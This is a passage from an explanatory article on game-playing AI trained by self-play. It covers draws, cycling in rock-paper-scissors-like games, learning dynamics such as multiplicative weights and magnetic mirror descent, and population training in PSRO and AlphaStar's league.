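AlphaZero learns differently, but a similar problem could affect it. It trains its network to predict both the moves its search rates highest and the final results of its games. If every game were drawn, the network could predict 0 for every position and always be right, and the search would have no useful values to compare. The randomness in AlphaZero's training games probably helps prevent this, because it produces unbalanced positions that one side can win.

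### Drawing without playing perfectly

An agent can draw every game and still have a fairly high error rate. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to choose the best move in tic-tac-toe positions. They rewarded the models for choosing any move that a full search of the game had found to be best, and did not use self-play.

The strongest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, then played complete games against several larger commercial models. It drew all 16 games against one of them, up from none before training. It had also forfeited 121 of its 160 games overall before training, by making illegal or unreadable moves, but it never forfeited afterward.

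But across all its completed games, only 77% of the trained model's moves were optimal. At that rate, a player would make four optimal moves in a row only about 35% of the time, so sixteen flawless games in a row would be extremely unlikely unless the model kept playing nearly the same game. It may have made fewer mistakes in these 16 games than in the others, or its opponent may not have exploited its mistakes. Stronger opponents did, and the model lost 84 of its 154 games. Whether it passes the outcome test therefore depends on the opponent.

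Tic-tac-toe is also forgiving, because several moves often preserve the draw. The model chose a best move 86.9% of the time when there were two or more, but only 62.1% of the time when there was just one. It also treated equivalent positions inconsistently. Rotating or reflecting the board rotates or reflects the best move with it, but on pairs of equivalent boards that each had a single best move, the model chose matching moves only about 60% of the time.

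Nagar and Tan also looked for signs that the model represented its situation internally. They trained simple classifiers to predict from its internal activity whether the player to move had a guaranteed win, had to block a threat or was in a drawn position, among other categories. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 afterwards. Training made the model much better at the game but did not make these categories easier to predict from its internal activity.

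The model could still work out the situation later, since the classifiers read its activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. It sometimes wrote out plans several moves long, but its written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what it has recognized either. In one case it planned to force a win from a position that was already lost, and the plan had the opponent replying on an occupied square, yet the move it chose was optimal.

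### Choosing among drawing moves

Even a perfect player can have trouble with a drawn game, because the usual definition of perfect play does not say which drawing move to choose. Backward induction values each position by a rule called minimax:

v(position) = the largest value of −v(next position) over all legal moves

The minus sign is there because a good position for the opponent is a bad one for the player who has just moved. If the best available value is 0, every move that keeps the draw is equally good.

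In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening moves have a minimax value of 0. After X opens in a corner, however, every reply except the centre lets X force a win. After any other opening, four of the eight replies do. If O replies at random, X therefore gets a winning position seven times out of eight with a corner opening and only half the time otherwise. The minimax value alone does not distinguish the corner from the other openings, just as it did not distinguish between the draws in Nine Men's Morris, which Gévay and Danner had to rank separately.

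In the variant of chess where players can capture their own pieces, AlphaZero sometimes captured its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning. Tomašev and colleagues explain that the program had no incentive to win quickly. A slow win counted as much as a fast one, so losing the queen made no difference as long as the program could still win.

When several moves all lead to a draw under perfect play, the choice between them can still matter a great deal against an opponent that makes mistakes. Even if chess is such a draw, AlphaZero won many games against Stockfish, one of the best engines of the time. VentureBeat reported that it won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games. The other 839 were draws.

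Chess engines can try to win more such points with a setting called contempt. In its simplest form, it makes the engine count a draw as slightly worse than 0. Instead of the usual value, W − L, the engine maximizes

W − L − cD

where D is the chance of a draw and c is the amount of contempt. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw and another gives a 22% chance of winning, a 53% chance of drawing and a 25% chance of losing. Without contempt, the first move is worth 0 and the second −0.03, so the engine takes the draw. With c = 0.1, they are worth −0.1 and −0.083, and it takes the risk. Leela Chess Zero's version, described in 2023, instead adjusts the forecast itself for an assumed difference in strength.

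If the forecast in the example is right, contempt leads the agent to choose a riskier move that produces three more losses than wins in every 100 games. That move improves the agent's results only if the opponent is weaker than the forecast implies.

Ordinary self-play does little to teach a program contempt, which means avoiding draws against weaker opponents, because its opponent is always about as strong as itself. The program can learn which positions its own copy plays badly, but these may not be the ones that trouble a person or a different engine. The operator therefore has to tell the program when its opponent is weaker. Without that information, the program may accept a draw that it should avoid against that opponent, even if it evaluates the position accurately.

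### Nim, where a win exists but self-play misses it

The chess results fit the idea that self-play agents learn to draw because perfect play leads to a draw. Nim can help show how far we can trust this kind of inference, because its true result is known exactly. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter from the last heap wins. There are no draws, so one player can always force a win.

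A simple rule shows which player it is. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise that player can win by making all the columns even. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

3 = 011
4 = 100
5 = 101

The left column has two 1s, the middle column has one and the right column has two. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 1, or 001, and makes every column even. The opponent's next move will make at least one column odd, whatever it is.

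In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. The programs learned to play well only on boards with fewer than ten heaps, although Zhou and Riis had expected the method to handle more than 50. Learning slowed dramatically as the boards grew, and adjusting the training settings made little difference.

On large boards, the part of the network that suggests moves was no better than random at finding good ones, and the part that estimates values was no better than random at telling won positions from lost ones. Search could make up for this on small boards and near the end of a game, where it could examine nearly every continuation, but on a large board it had to rely on these estimates.

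Nim seems harder than chess for a neural network to learn through self-play because a small detail can reverse the result. When every heap has a single counter, the player to move wins if the number of heaps is odd and loses if it is even. If one space that may or may not hold a heap is hidden, the rest of the board gives no clue about who is winning, even if 49 other heaps are visible. But someone who can see most of a chess board can usually make a reasonable guess. A network can therefore start with a rough estimate in chess and improve it through self-play, whereas in Nim an estimate based on a nearly correct picture of the position may be no better than a blind guess.

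Zhou and Riis also found a chess position that contains a small Nim-like puzzle. The pawns on one side of the board act like heaps of three and two counters, from which a player may take only one or two at a time. A player wins by making the heaps equal and then copying the opponent's moves. Leela's network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move only 20.7%. With a little search, Leela found the winning move almost immediately. The puzzle was small enough for search to solve, which is also why this weakness usually does little harm to strong chess programs.

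Nim can't end in a draw, so these experiments don't test whether self-play can recognize one. They do show that failing to find a win is weak evidence that none exists. On a large Nim board, two equally weak copies of an agent could each win about half their games, and the starting position would look balanced even though one side could force a win. We can detect this mistake in Nim by using the binary rule, but nobody has such a rule for the opening position in chess.

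## Why self-play can cycle instead of settling

A program that has learned to draw at chess can keep playing the same drawing moves for the rest of its training. In rock-paper-scissors, each of the three moves loses to another, so none is safe to keep repeating. Unless a program plays all three equally often, some move beats its current mix on average, so training against itself pushes it to change.

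Self-play cycles when strategies keep replacing one another during training without lasting improvement. Two other patterns look similar but involve no change in strategy. Three finished agents may have a non-transitive ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A single agent may also vary its moves while following a fixed strategy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time. Detecting cycling requires saving copies of an agent during training and testing later copies against earlier ones.

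*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) trained an agent to play ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, in which it could remember the last three rounds. The study used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and saved 100 copies of the agent over 12,800 matches. When the agent trained only against its current self, each copy beat the ones saved just before it and lost to the ones saved just after. Against copies from further back, it alternated between winning and losing.

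When the agent drew its opponents evenly from its whole history, most copies beat most of their predecessors. When it drew them only from the more recent half, it tended to beat the copies in that half but lost to slightly older ones. These results come from one training run per method, although Hernandez and colleagues describe them as representative of many.

### The assumption behind plain self-play

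Plain self-play assumes that an agent which beats the previous version has become better in general. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, spell out when this is true. Write φ(v, w) for the result of agent v against agent w, with positive numbers for wins and negative ones for losses. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f such that

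φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, each agent has a rating and the higher-rated agent wins, so if each new agent beats the last, the newest beats all its predecessors. A game is cyclic if every agent's results average to zero over all possible opponents, so gains against some opponents always come with losses against others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

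Their disc game is purely cyclic. Each agent is a point in a disc, and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

where v₁ and v₂ are the coordinates of v. In geometric terms, an agent beats opponents that lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. Both wins and losses grow with distance from the centre. Suppose self-play starts at (1, 0) in a disc of radius 1, and each new agent is the best response to the one before:

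| Agent | Position | Score against previous agent | Score against agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | – | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |

Agent 4 is the result of three successive improvements, but it loses to agent 1, so agent 5, which is trained to beat agent 4, is the same as agent 1. An agent at the centre would tie with every other agent, but the learner never goes there because some point on the edge always does better against the latest opponent. Three evenly spaced points on the edge reproduce rock-paper-scissors.

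Best responses can also cycle in games where the players take turns and see everything. In an example from Schmid's *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the first player goes left or right and the second player replies. A best response to an opponent who always goes left needs a good reply only on the left, so it may blunder on the right. The first player then switches to the right. The second player fixes that reply, but training no longer tests the reply on the left, which may become a blunder. Schmid notes that this cannot happen if the second player always learns the best reply to both moves, including the one the opponent is not making. That is one reason to add randomness to a chess program's training games, as AlphaZero's designers did.

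### One step of learning, worked by hand

Neural networks usually change their strategy gradually instead of jumping to a best response. A simple model of gradual learning is the multiplicative weights rule, which makes an action more likely in proportion to how well it has just done:

new probability = old probability × exp(η × payoff) / Z

Here η is the step size, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

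Suppose a learner plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) against a copy of itself. Rock beats the copy's scissors 20% of the time and loses to its paper 30% of the time, so its average payoff is −0.1. Paper's average payoff is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors' is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. With a step size of 1, the learner multiplies each probability by e raised to that move's payoff, which gives 0.5 × e^−0.1 = 0.452, 0.3 × e^0.3 = 0.405 and 0.2 × e^−0.2 = 0.164. These add up to 1.021, and dividing by this total gives new probabilities of about (0.443, 0.397, 0.160).

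The product of the three probabilities is a convenient measure of progress. It is largest at the equilibrium, where it is 1/27, or about 0.037, and it falls towards zero as any action disappears. Repeating the step gives:

| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.397 | 0.160 | 0.028 | 0.28 |
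| 2 | 0.340 | 0.511 | 0.149 | 0.026 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.616 | 0.240 | 0.021 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.076 | 0.385 | 0.540 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

The favourite move changes from rock to paper to scissors, as it does with best responses, while the product keeps falling. Exploitability goes up and down, so someone who checked only at step 2 would think training was working.

The product falls because of the division by Z. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so multiplying by the exponentials leaves the product unchanged. Z is the average of exp(η × payoff) under the learner's own strategy. The learner's average payoff against its copy is 0, and an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so Z is at least e⁰ = 1. It equals 1 only when all three payoffs are 0, which happens only at the equilibrium. From any other starting point, every step lowers the product and moves play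 away from the equilibrium.

Smaller steps slow the drift without stopping it. One step of size 1 reduces the product by about 6%, whereas ten steps of size 0.1 reduce it by less than 1%. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) proves that the same drift occurs in every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the actions. However small the fixed step size, after some point there is always at least one action that the learner almost never plays. If that equilibrium is the only one and the steps are small enough, at least two of the probabilities keep falling arbitrarily close to zero and recovering. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) shows that the drift also occurs with a wider family of learning rules and with some step sizes that shrink over time.

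In every row of the table, the learner scores exactly 0 against its copy, which is the true value of the game, so a value estimate trained on these games would be perfect. But at step 4, an opponent who always played scissors would gain 0.47 points a round. The learner therefore passes the value test of whether it recognizes that it cannot win, but fails the outcome test.

### Continuous learning goes round in a loop

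If the steps become infinitely small, multiplicative weights turns into the replicator dynamics, which biologists use as a model of natural selection:

dxₐ/dt = xₐ × (payoff of a − average payoff)

where xₐ is the probability of action a. Dividing both sides by xₐ shows that the logarithm of each probability changes at a rate equal to the action's payoff minus the average. In rock-paper-scissors against a copy, the payoffs add up to zero and the average is zero, so the three logarithms have a constant sum. The product therefore stays at 0.030 forever. The strategy follows a closed loop around the equilibrium, getting neither closer nor further away overall.

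*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version of this result. Its learners choose the mix of actions that maximizes total past payoff minus a penalty for lopsided mixes. The replicator dynamics correspond to one choice of penalty. In a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, these learners return arbitrarily close to their starting point infinitely often, for almost every starting point.

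The proof first considers a cloud of possible starting points, plotted by the differences between the actions' accumulated payoffs. Learning can stretch and bend the cloud, but its volume stays the same because the payoff of each action depends only on what the opponent does. The cloud therefore cannot shrink to a single point. The proof then shows that the cloud stays within a bounded region, using a quantity that never changes during learning, like the product in rock-paper-scissors. Given these two facts, a theorem of Poincaré's guarantees that almost every path comes back close to where it started.

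If no equilibrium uses every action, the learner gradually stops playing the actions that appear in no equilibrium and keeps moving among the rest. It is certain to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure.

Self-play can cycle even when the game has a safe move. Like Duersch and colleagues, Schmid adds an unbeaten fourth move to rock-paper-scissors. Schmid's move, water, draws against everything, but a best-responding learner can still cycle through the other three. Under the replicator dynamics, the probability of playing water never changes, because water always scores 0 and so does the learner's average game against a copy of itself. A learner that starts by playing water a quarter of the time does so forever. Under multiplicative weights, the division by Z makes water less likely at every step, unless the other three moves start out exactly in balance,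 so the learner gradually gives up its only safe move. If water instead won a small amount against each of the others, it would be the only equilibrium, and the continuous learner would settle on it.

### Why average play can settle when current play does not

The same calculation shows why averaging helps. In the replicator dynamics against a copy, the payoff that an action accumulates up to time T equals the change in the logarithm of its probability:

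total payoff of a = log xₐ(T) − log xₐ(0) ≤ log(1/xₐ(0))

The inequality holds because a probability is never above 1, so its logarithm is never above 0. Dividing by T gives the action's payoff against the learner's average strategy over the whole period. The average strategy's exploitability is therefore at most log(1/p)/T, where p is the smallest starting probability. For the learner that started at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), this bound is about 1.61/T, or less than 0.02 by time 100. However, its current strategy keeps returning to a point where an opponent can gain 0.3 a round.

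When researchers say that learning converges in a zero-sum game, they often mean only that the players' average strategies over time converge. Last-iterate convergence is stronger and requires the current strategies to converge too. For multiplicative weights with a fixed step size, the standard proof guarantees convergence of the average only up to an error proportional to the step size. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) shows that average strategies can still converge with fixed step sizes in games with two strategies per player.

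Averaging does not rescue every learner. Schmid gives a game in which the row player receives these amounts from the column player:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1 | −2 |
| Row plays B | −2 | 4 |

If both players keep switching to the best response to the other's last choice, each plays A half the time. At equilibrium, each plays A two-thirds of the time, and the game has value 0. A column player who always chooses A gains an average of 0.5 a round against a row player who mixes evenly. This problem doesn't show up in rock-paper-scissors, because a learner that cycles through the three moves plays each a third of the time, as the equilibrium requires.

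Averaging works when regret is low, where regret is the amount by which the best single action in hindsight would have outscored the learner. Schmid proves that if both players' regret per round falls to zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

Fictitious play also brings the average strategies to an equilibrium, but it can be slow. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran it for 512 rounds on phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. The result had an exploitability of 0.10, compared with 0.0004 for a good regret-minimizing method. Averaging is also awkward for neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their strategies. A program has to keep many old networks or train another one to imitate them.

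### Looking one step ahead

Another remedy changes the learning rule so that the current strategy settles. One way is to respond to the opponent's predicted next strategy instead of its current one. In the example, the learner first computes the ordinary step to (0.443, 0.397, 0.160) without taking it. It then calculates the payoffs against that strategy, about (−0.236, 0.283, −0.046), and applies them to the original probabilities, which gives roughly (0.401, 0.405, 0.194). The product of the three probabilities rises from 0.030 to 0.032, so play has moved towards the equilibrium with the same game, starting point and step size.

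Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) prove in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that the current strategy converges under a related rule, optimistic multiplicative weights, which uses recent payoffs to predict the next ones. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves that when a game has only one equilibrium, another variant reduces the distance to it at every step until play is close.

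### Pulling play towards a reference policy

Larger self-play systems more often use regularization, which penalizes the learner for moving too far from a chosen reference policy. Magnetic mirror descent, a method from 2023, picks the new policy π that maximizes

average payoff − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current policy)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The last term limits the step size. The middle term pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, often one that plays every action with equal probability, and α sets the strength of the pull. Without the middle term, the rule is ordinary multiplicative weights.

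In the worked example, with a step size of 1, an equal-probability reference and α = 0.2, the first step gives about (0.427, 0.390, 0.183). The product of the three probabilities rises slightly, to 0.0305. With α = 0.05 it falls to 0.0289, because the pull is too weak for such a large step. Close to the equilibrium, a step size of 1 requires α above about 0.155, but α = 0.05 is enough if the step size is below about 0.3.

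Rock-paper-scissors flatters this method, since its equilibrium is the reference policy. In most games, a constant pull towards equal probabilities makes the learner settle somewhere near the equilibrium instead of on it. DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego, deals with this by moving the reference. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe three steps:

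1. Change the rewards so that a player loses something for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does, and gains something when the opponent does so.
2. Train on the changed game until the policy settles. The penalty guarantees that the replicator dynamics do settle here, because the distance to the resting point always shrinks.
3. Make the policy that results the new reference, and start again.

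In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. Starting from a reference strategy that shows heads 99.9% of the time, the first round of training settles with one player showing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Repeating the calculation with these as the new references gives about 47% and 39%. In theory, the points where successive rounds settle converge to the equilibrium of the original game.

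Perolat and colleagues say that the method converges to an approximate equilibrium instead of "cycling" around it. This has been proved for the idealized version, but they could not check it directly for the neural network, because measuring exploitability requires finding a best response, which is infeasible in a game as large as Stratego. They report that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players and more than 97% of its games against other programs. These results are good evidence of strength, but a program could beat all these opponents and still have a weakness that none of them found.

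### A large comparison of self-play methods

Rudolph and colleagues chose games small enough for exact measurements but large enough to need neural networks. They used phantom tic-tac-toe, 3 × 3 Hex with hidden moves, a variant of each in which a player who tries to play on an occupied space loses a turn, and a dice-bluffing game. Each game has millions of situations that a player could need to tell apart, and a program can calculate a policy's exact exploitability in under two minutes.

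Rudolph and colleagues compared seven methods. Three of them, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, are fairly ordinary policy-gradient algorithms, which they trained by plain self-play against the current policy. The other four were the algorithm behind DeepNash and one method each based on fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimization. For every combination of method and game, they tried 50 settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times from new random starts. The 7,000 training runs lasted 10 million steps each and took more than 345,000 hours of processor time in total.

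None of the specialized methods outperformed the three policy-gradient algorithms, which performed about equally well. The DeepNash algorithm and the method based on fictitious play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. The double oracle method often failed almost completely. In the four tic-tac-toe and Hex games, its median exploitability across settings was between 0.99 and 1, where 1 means losing every game to a best response.

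The settings probably explain much of plain self-play's bad reputation. Policy-gradient algorithms often include an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random, which works much like a pull towards equal probabilities. The best strengths for this bonus were between 0.05 and 0.2, but seven popular libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. Hernandez and colleagues used 0.01 in the experiment where PPO cycled. A stronger bonus might have reduced the cycling, although training against the whole history prevented it with the bonus still at 0.01.

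The result is strong evidence that plain self-play need not fail in games with hidden information, but weaker evidence about which method is best. Four of the five games are similar. In the hidden-move version of Hex, the first player can always win without randomizing, so that game is a poor test of whether a learner can settle on a mixed strategy. Rudolph and colleagues tested only one version of each specialized approach, and their preliminary runs suggested that all the methods would keep improving after 10 million steps.

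The policies were not close to perfect either. After 10 million steps, the tested version of magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in the lost-turn version of Hex. Low exploitability at the end of training shows that a run did not end far from equilibrium, but the policy could still be circling it in a small loop.

### Which claims of inevitable cycling hold up

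In two-player zero-sum games, whether self-play cycles depends on the learning rule as well as the game. The theorems of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, Cheung, and Bailey and Piliouras cover some of the most natural rules, but they do not apply once the learner looks ahead or has a strong enough pull towards a reference policy. Self-play can therefore settle in rock-paper-scissors or poker, although it is reasonable to expect cycling from a learner that has neither safeguard and trains only against its latest self.

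Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove a more sweeping result in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*. For some games, no deterministic learning rule can lead players to the equilibria from every starting point. The proof assumes only that the rule changes the players' strategies smoothly, leaves them unchanged at an equilibrium, and has some measure of distance that always falls until the players reach equilibrium.

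The proof uses a game with three actions per player in which the equilibria form a closed loop. If a rule steadily drew every possible strategy to the loop, a thin band around the loop would have the same basic shape as the set of all strategies. But the band has a hole in the middle and the full set does not, so no such rule can exist.

This game is not zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, any mixture of two equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy, so the set of equilibria cannot have a hole, and this obstacle does not arise. The game is also degenerate, meaning that its loop of equilibria depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. For every non-degenerate game, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that converges. The rule moves the players straight towards an equilibrium chosen in advance, slowing down as they have less to gain by changing strategy.

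That rule is of little practical use, because using it requires finding an equilibrium first, and no known algorithm can do this efficiently for games in general. Milionis and colleagues suspect that any rule that always converges in non-degenerate games has the same drawback. They also show that slightly changing the payoffs of their example does not always make convergence possible. In a whole family of nearby games, no rule that stays put at every approximate equilibrium can reliably reach even approximate equilibria. The theorem does not cover rules that involve chance. A learner that keeps jumping to random strategies will eventually land close to an equilibrium, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

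## What training against a population changes

Unlike plain self-play, training against a population keeps old versions available as opponents, which gives the learner a kind of memory. Its members can also play in different styles, so the learner has to cope with several at once. Hernandez and colleagues drew opponents from an agent's whole history, which adds only the memory, because every opponent is an earlier version of the same agent.

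Researchers can also compare populations in games where single strategies have no ranking. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) point out in *NeuPL* that in rock-paper-scissors, a player who can choose between rock and paper will always beat one who has only scissors. The measure, called relative population performance, is the value of the game in which each side picks, possibly at random, from its own set of strategies.

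### Policy-space response oracles on rock-paper-scissors

The best-known method for growing a population is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It generalizes the double oracle algorithm by using reinforcement learning to approximate best responses that can't be computed exactly. It also keeps a table of the members' payoffs against one another and uses it to set how often the next learner faces each member.

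PSRO takes the same steps as double oracle, from Rock to Paper to Scissors, when each new strategy is an exact best response to the equilibrium mix. The payoff tables show how the mix changes. Each entry is the row player's score.

Stage 1:

| | Rock |
|---|---|
| Rock | 0 |

The only possible mix is to always play Rock, and Paper beats it.

Stage 2:

| | Rock | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 |
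| Paper | +1 | 0 |

Paper does better than Rock whatever the opponent picks, so the mix is now all Paper, and Scissors beats it.

Stage 3:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The mix is now a third of each, and PSRO stops because every move scores 0 against it.

The exploitability of the mix at the three stages is 1, 1 and 0. The population has doubled by stage 2, but an opponent can still win every round. Lanctot and colleagues note that in the worst case the method has to add every strategy in the game, and that rock-paper-scissors is such a case because its only equilibrium uses all three moves. In a larger game, exploitability could stay high for a long time before it drops. This may partly explain why the double oracle method did so badly in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, where each training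 run had a fixed length.

PSRO would have behaved differently with another rule for mixing opponents. A learner that faced only the newest member would cycle, and one that faced all members equally often, as in fictitious play, would waste effort learning copies of existing members. Against an equal mix of Rock and Paper, for example, Paper averages +0.5 and Scissors 0, so the third member would be a second Paper. Scissors would then tie with Paper as the best response and would be strictly better only once the population held three copies of Paper.

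The equilibrium mix avoids these copies, but Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained against it may not learn to handle situations that equilibrium play never reaches. As a compromise, they give every member of the population at least a small chance of being chosen as the opponent.

Populations also take a lot of computation. Filling in the table takes 45 pairings for 10 members and 4,950 for 100. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) attempts to avoid simulating these games. Liu and colleagues describe two other kinds of waste. Researchers often have to stop training a new member before it becomes a best response, so the population fills up with half-trained policies. Each new member may also have to relearn basic skills. Their method, NeuPL, stores the whole population in one neural network and keeps training all the members, so that what one learns can help the others.

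A large population can still lack variety. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports that networks randomly initialized with the default settings of PyTorch, a software library, all behaved much alike. They needed a custom initialization method to play in noticeably different ways.

### AlphaStar's league

The most famous agent trained against a population is AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Armies counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

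AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve of them then trained against one another for 44 days in a "league", which regularly saved frozen copies of them as new opponents and ended up with almost 900 players. The league had three types of agent:

| Type | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Themselves and all past players | Never |
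| Main exploiters | 3 | The main agents | Whenever they add a copy to the league |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | 25% of the time when they add a copy |

Only the main agents had to play well against everyone. DeepMind (2019) compares the exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing their weaknesses instead of trying to beat every possible opponent.

Main agents spent half their games on past players, chosen according to how hard they were to beat. If x is the agent's chance of beating a past player, that player's weight is

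(1 − x)ᵖ

where p is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With p = 1, an agent that beat three past players 100%, 80% and 40% of the time would play them in 0%, 25% and 75% of these games. Fictitious self-play would give each a third, and would waste games on the opponent that the agent always beats.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design separately in a smaller setup with one map and one of the game's three races. They first compared ways of choosing opponents, without any exploiters:

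| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69 |
| Past versions, mostly hard ones | 1,273 | 70 |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46 |
| Half current self, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71 |

Plain self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the best one, but it lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself. Adding past versions as opponents fixed this forgetting without making the agent weaker. Training only against past versions also prevented forgetting, but the agents improved much more slowly.

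Adding exploiters improved both strength and coverage. The main agent's rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693 with main exploiters, and to 1,824 with league exploiters as well. Over the same two steps, the relative population performance of the whole league rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

Human games made an even larger difference. An agent trained without them reached a rating of 149, compared with 936 for one that only imitated people. This test used no exploiters, so a full league might have done better, but much of AlphaStar's variety evidently came from people.

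The league still produced cycles. Among the players of one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time, and found about 3 million that involved an exploiter but only about 200 among main agents alone. The smaller number of main agents explains only a small part of this gap. Judging by how often each type added copies, main agents made up less than a third of the players, so trios of main agents were up to about 4% of all possible trios, but they accounted for less than 0.01% of the cycles. The population as a whole kept rotating through styles, while the main agents, which had to beat everyone, improved fairly steadily.

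A league can also lose its variety. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), Han, Xiong and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league with one main agent and four exploiters, and processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league built only a few types of unit. The researchers suspected that the agents were exploring too little. They restored variety by starting some exploiters from policies trained on human games that featured particular units or strategies. After this and other changes, their agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues later gave exploiters specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses.

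### The spinning top hypothesis

The more styles a population has to cover, the larger it needs to be. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where very bad players lose to nearly everyone. It widens in the middle, where players have many styles that counter one another, and narrows again at the top, where skill matters more than style.

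In the simplest version, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. Suppose a population contains all of one layer, and training finds a strategy that beats every member. The new strategy can't come from a lower layer, because strategies there lose to every strategy in the covered layer. It can't come from the same layer either, because it would already be in the population and would have to beat itself. It must therefore come from a higher layer, so training against a population that covers a whole layer cannot cycle. Covering a layer near the top takes fewer members.

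Real games are less tidy, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser grouping called Nash clustering. They find the equilibrium of the whole set of strategies, put every strategy it uses into the first cluster, then remove those strategies and repeat with the rest. An earlier cluster never does worse than a later one when the two play each other as populations, although its individual members may lose.

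They also prove that many games have long cycles, using strategies that send coded messages. Each strategy signals its identity through its opening moves, reads the opponent's identity from theirs, and looks up whether it is supposed to win, draw or lose. The two players then cooperate to produce that result. If each player can send n bits before the result is settled, about 2ⁿ strategies can have any pattern of results among themselves, including one long cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 such strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000 bits. But nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof is little help in predicting which cycles a learner is likely to meet.

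The evidence for the shape comes from experiments on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board. For most of these games, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random seeds of standard search programs, and added some designed to lose. The clusters were largest at middling skill. The disc game and Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, did not have this shape.

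"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also simulated learning with a population of fixed size. The population started with the weakest players, and at each step the oldest member was replaced by the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Populations above a critical size reached the best players in almost every game with the spinning-top shape. In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling.

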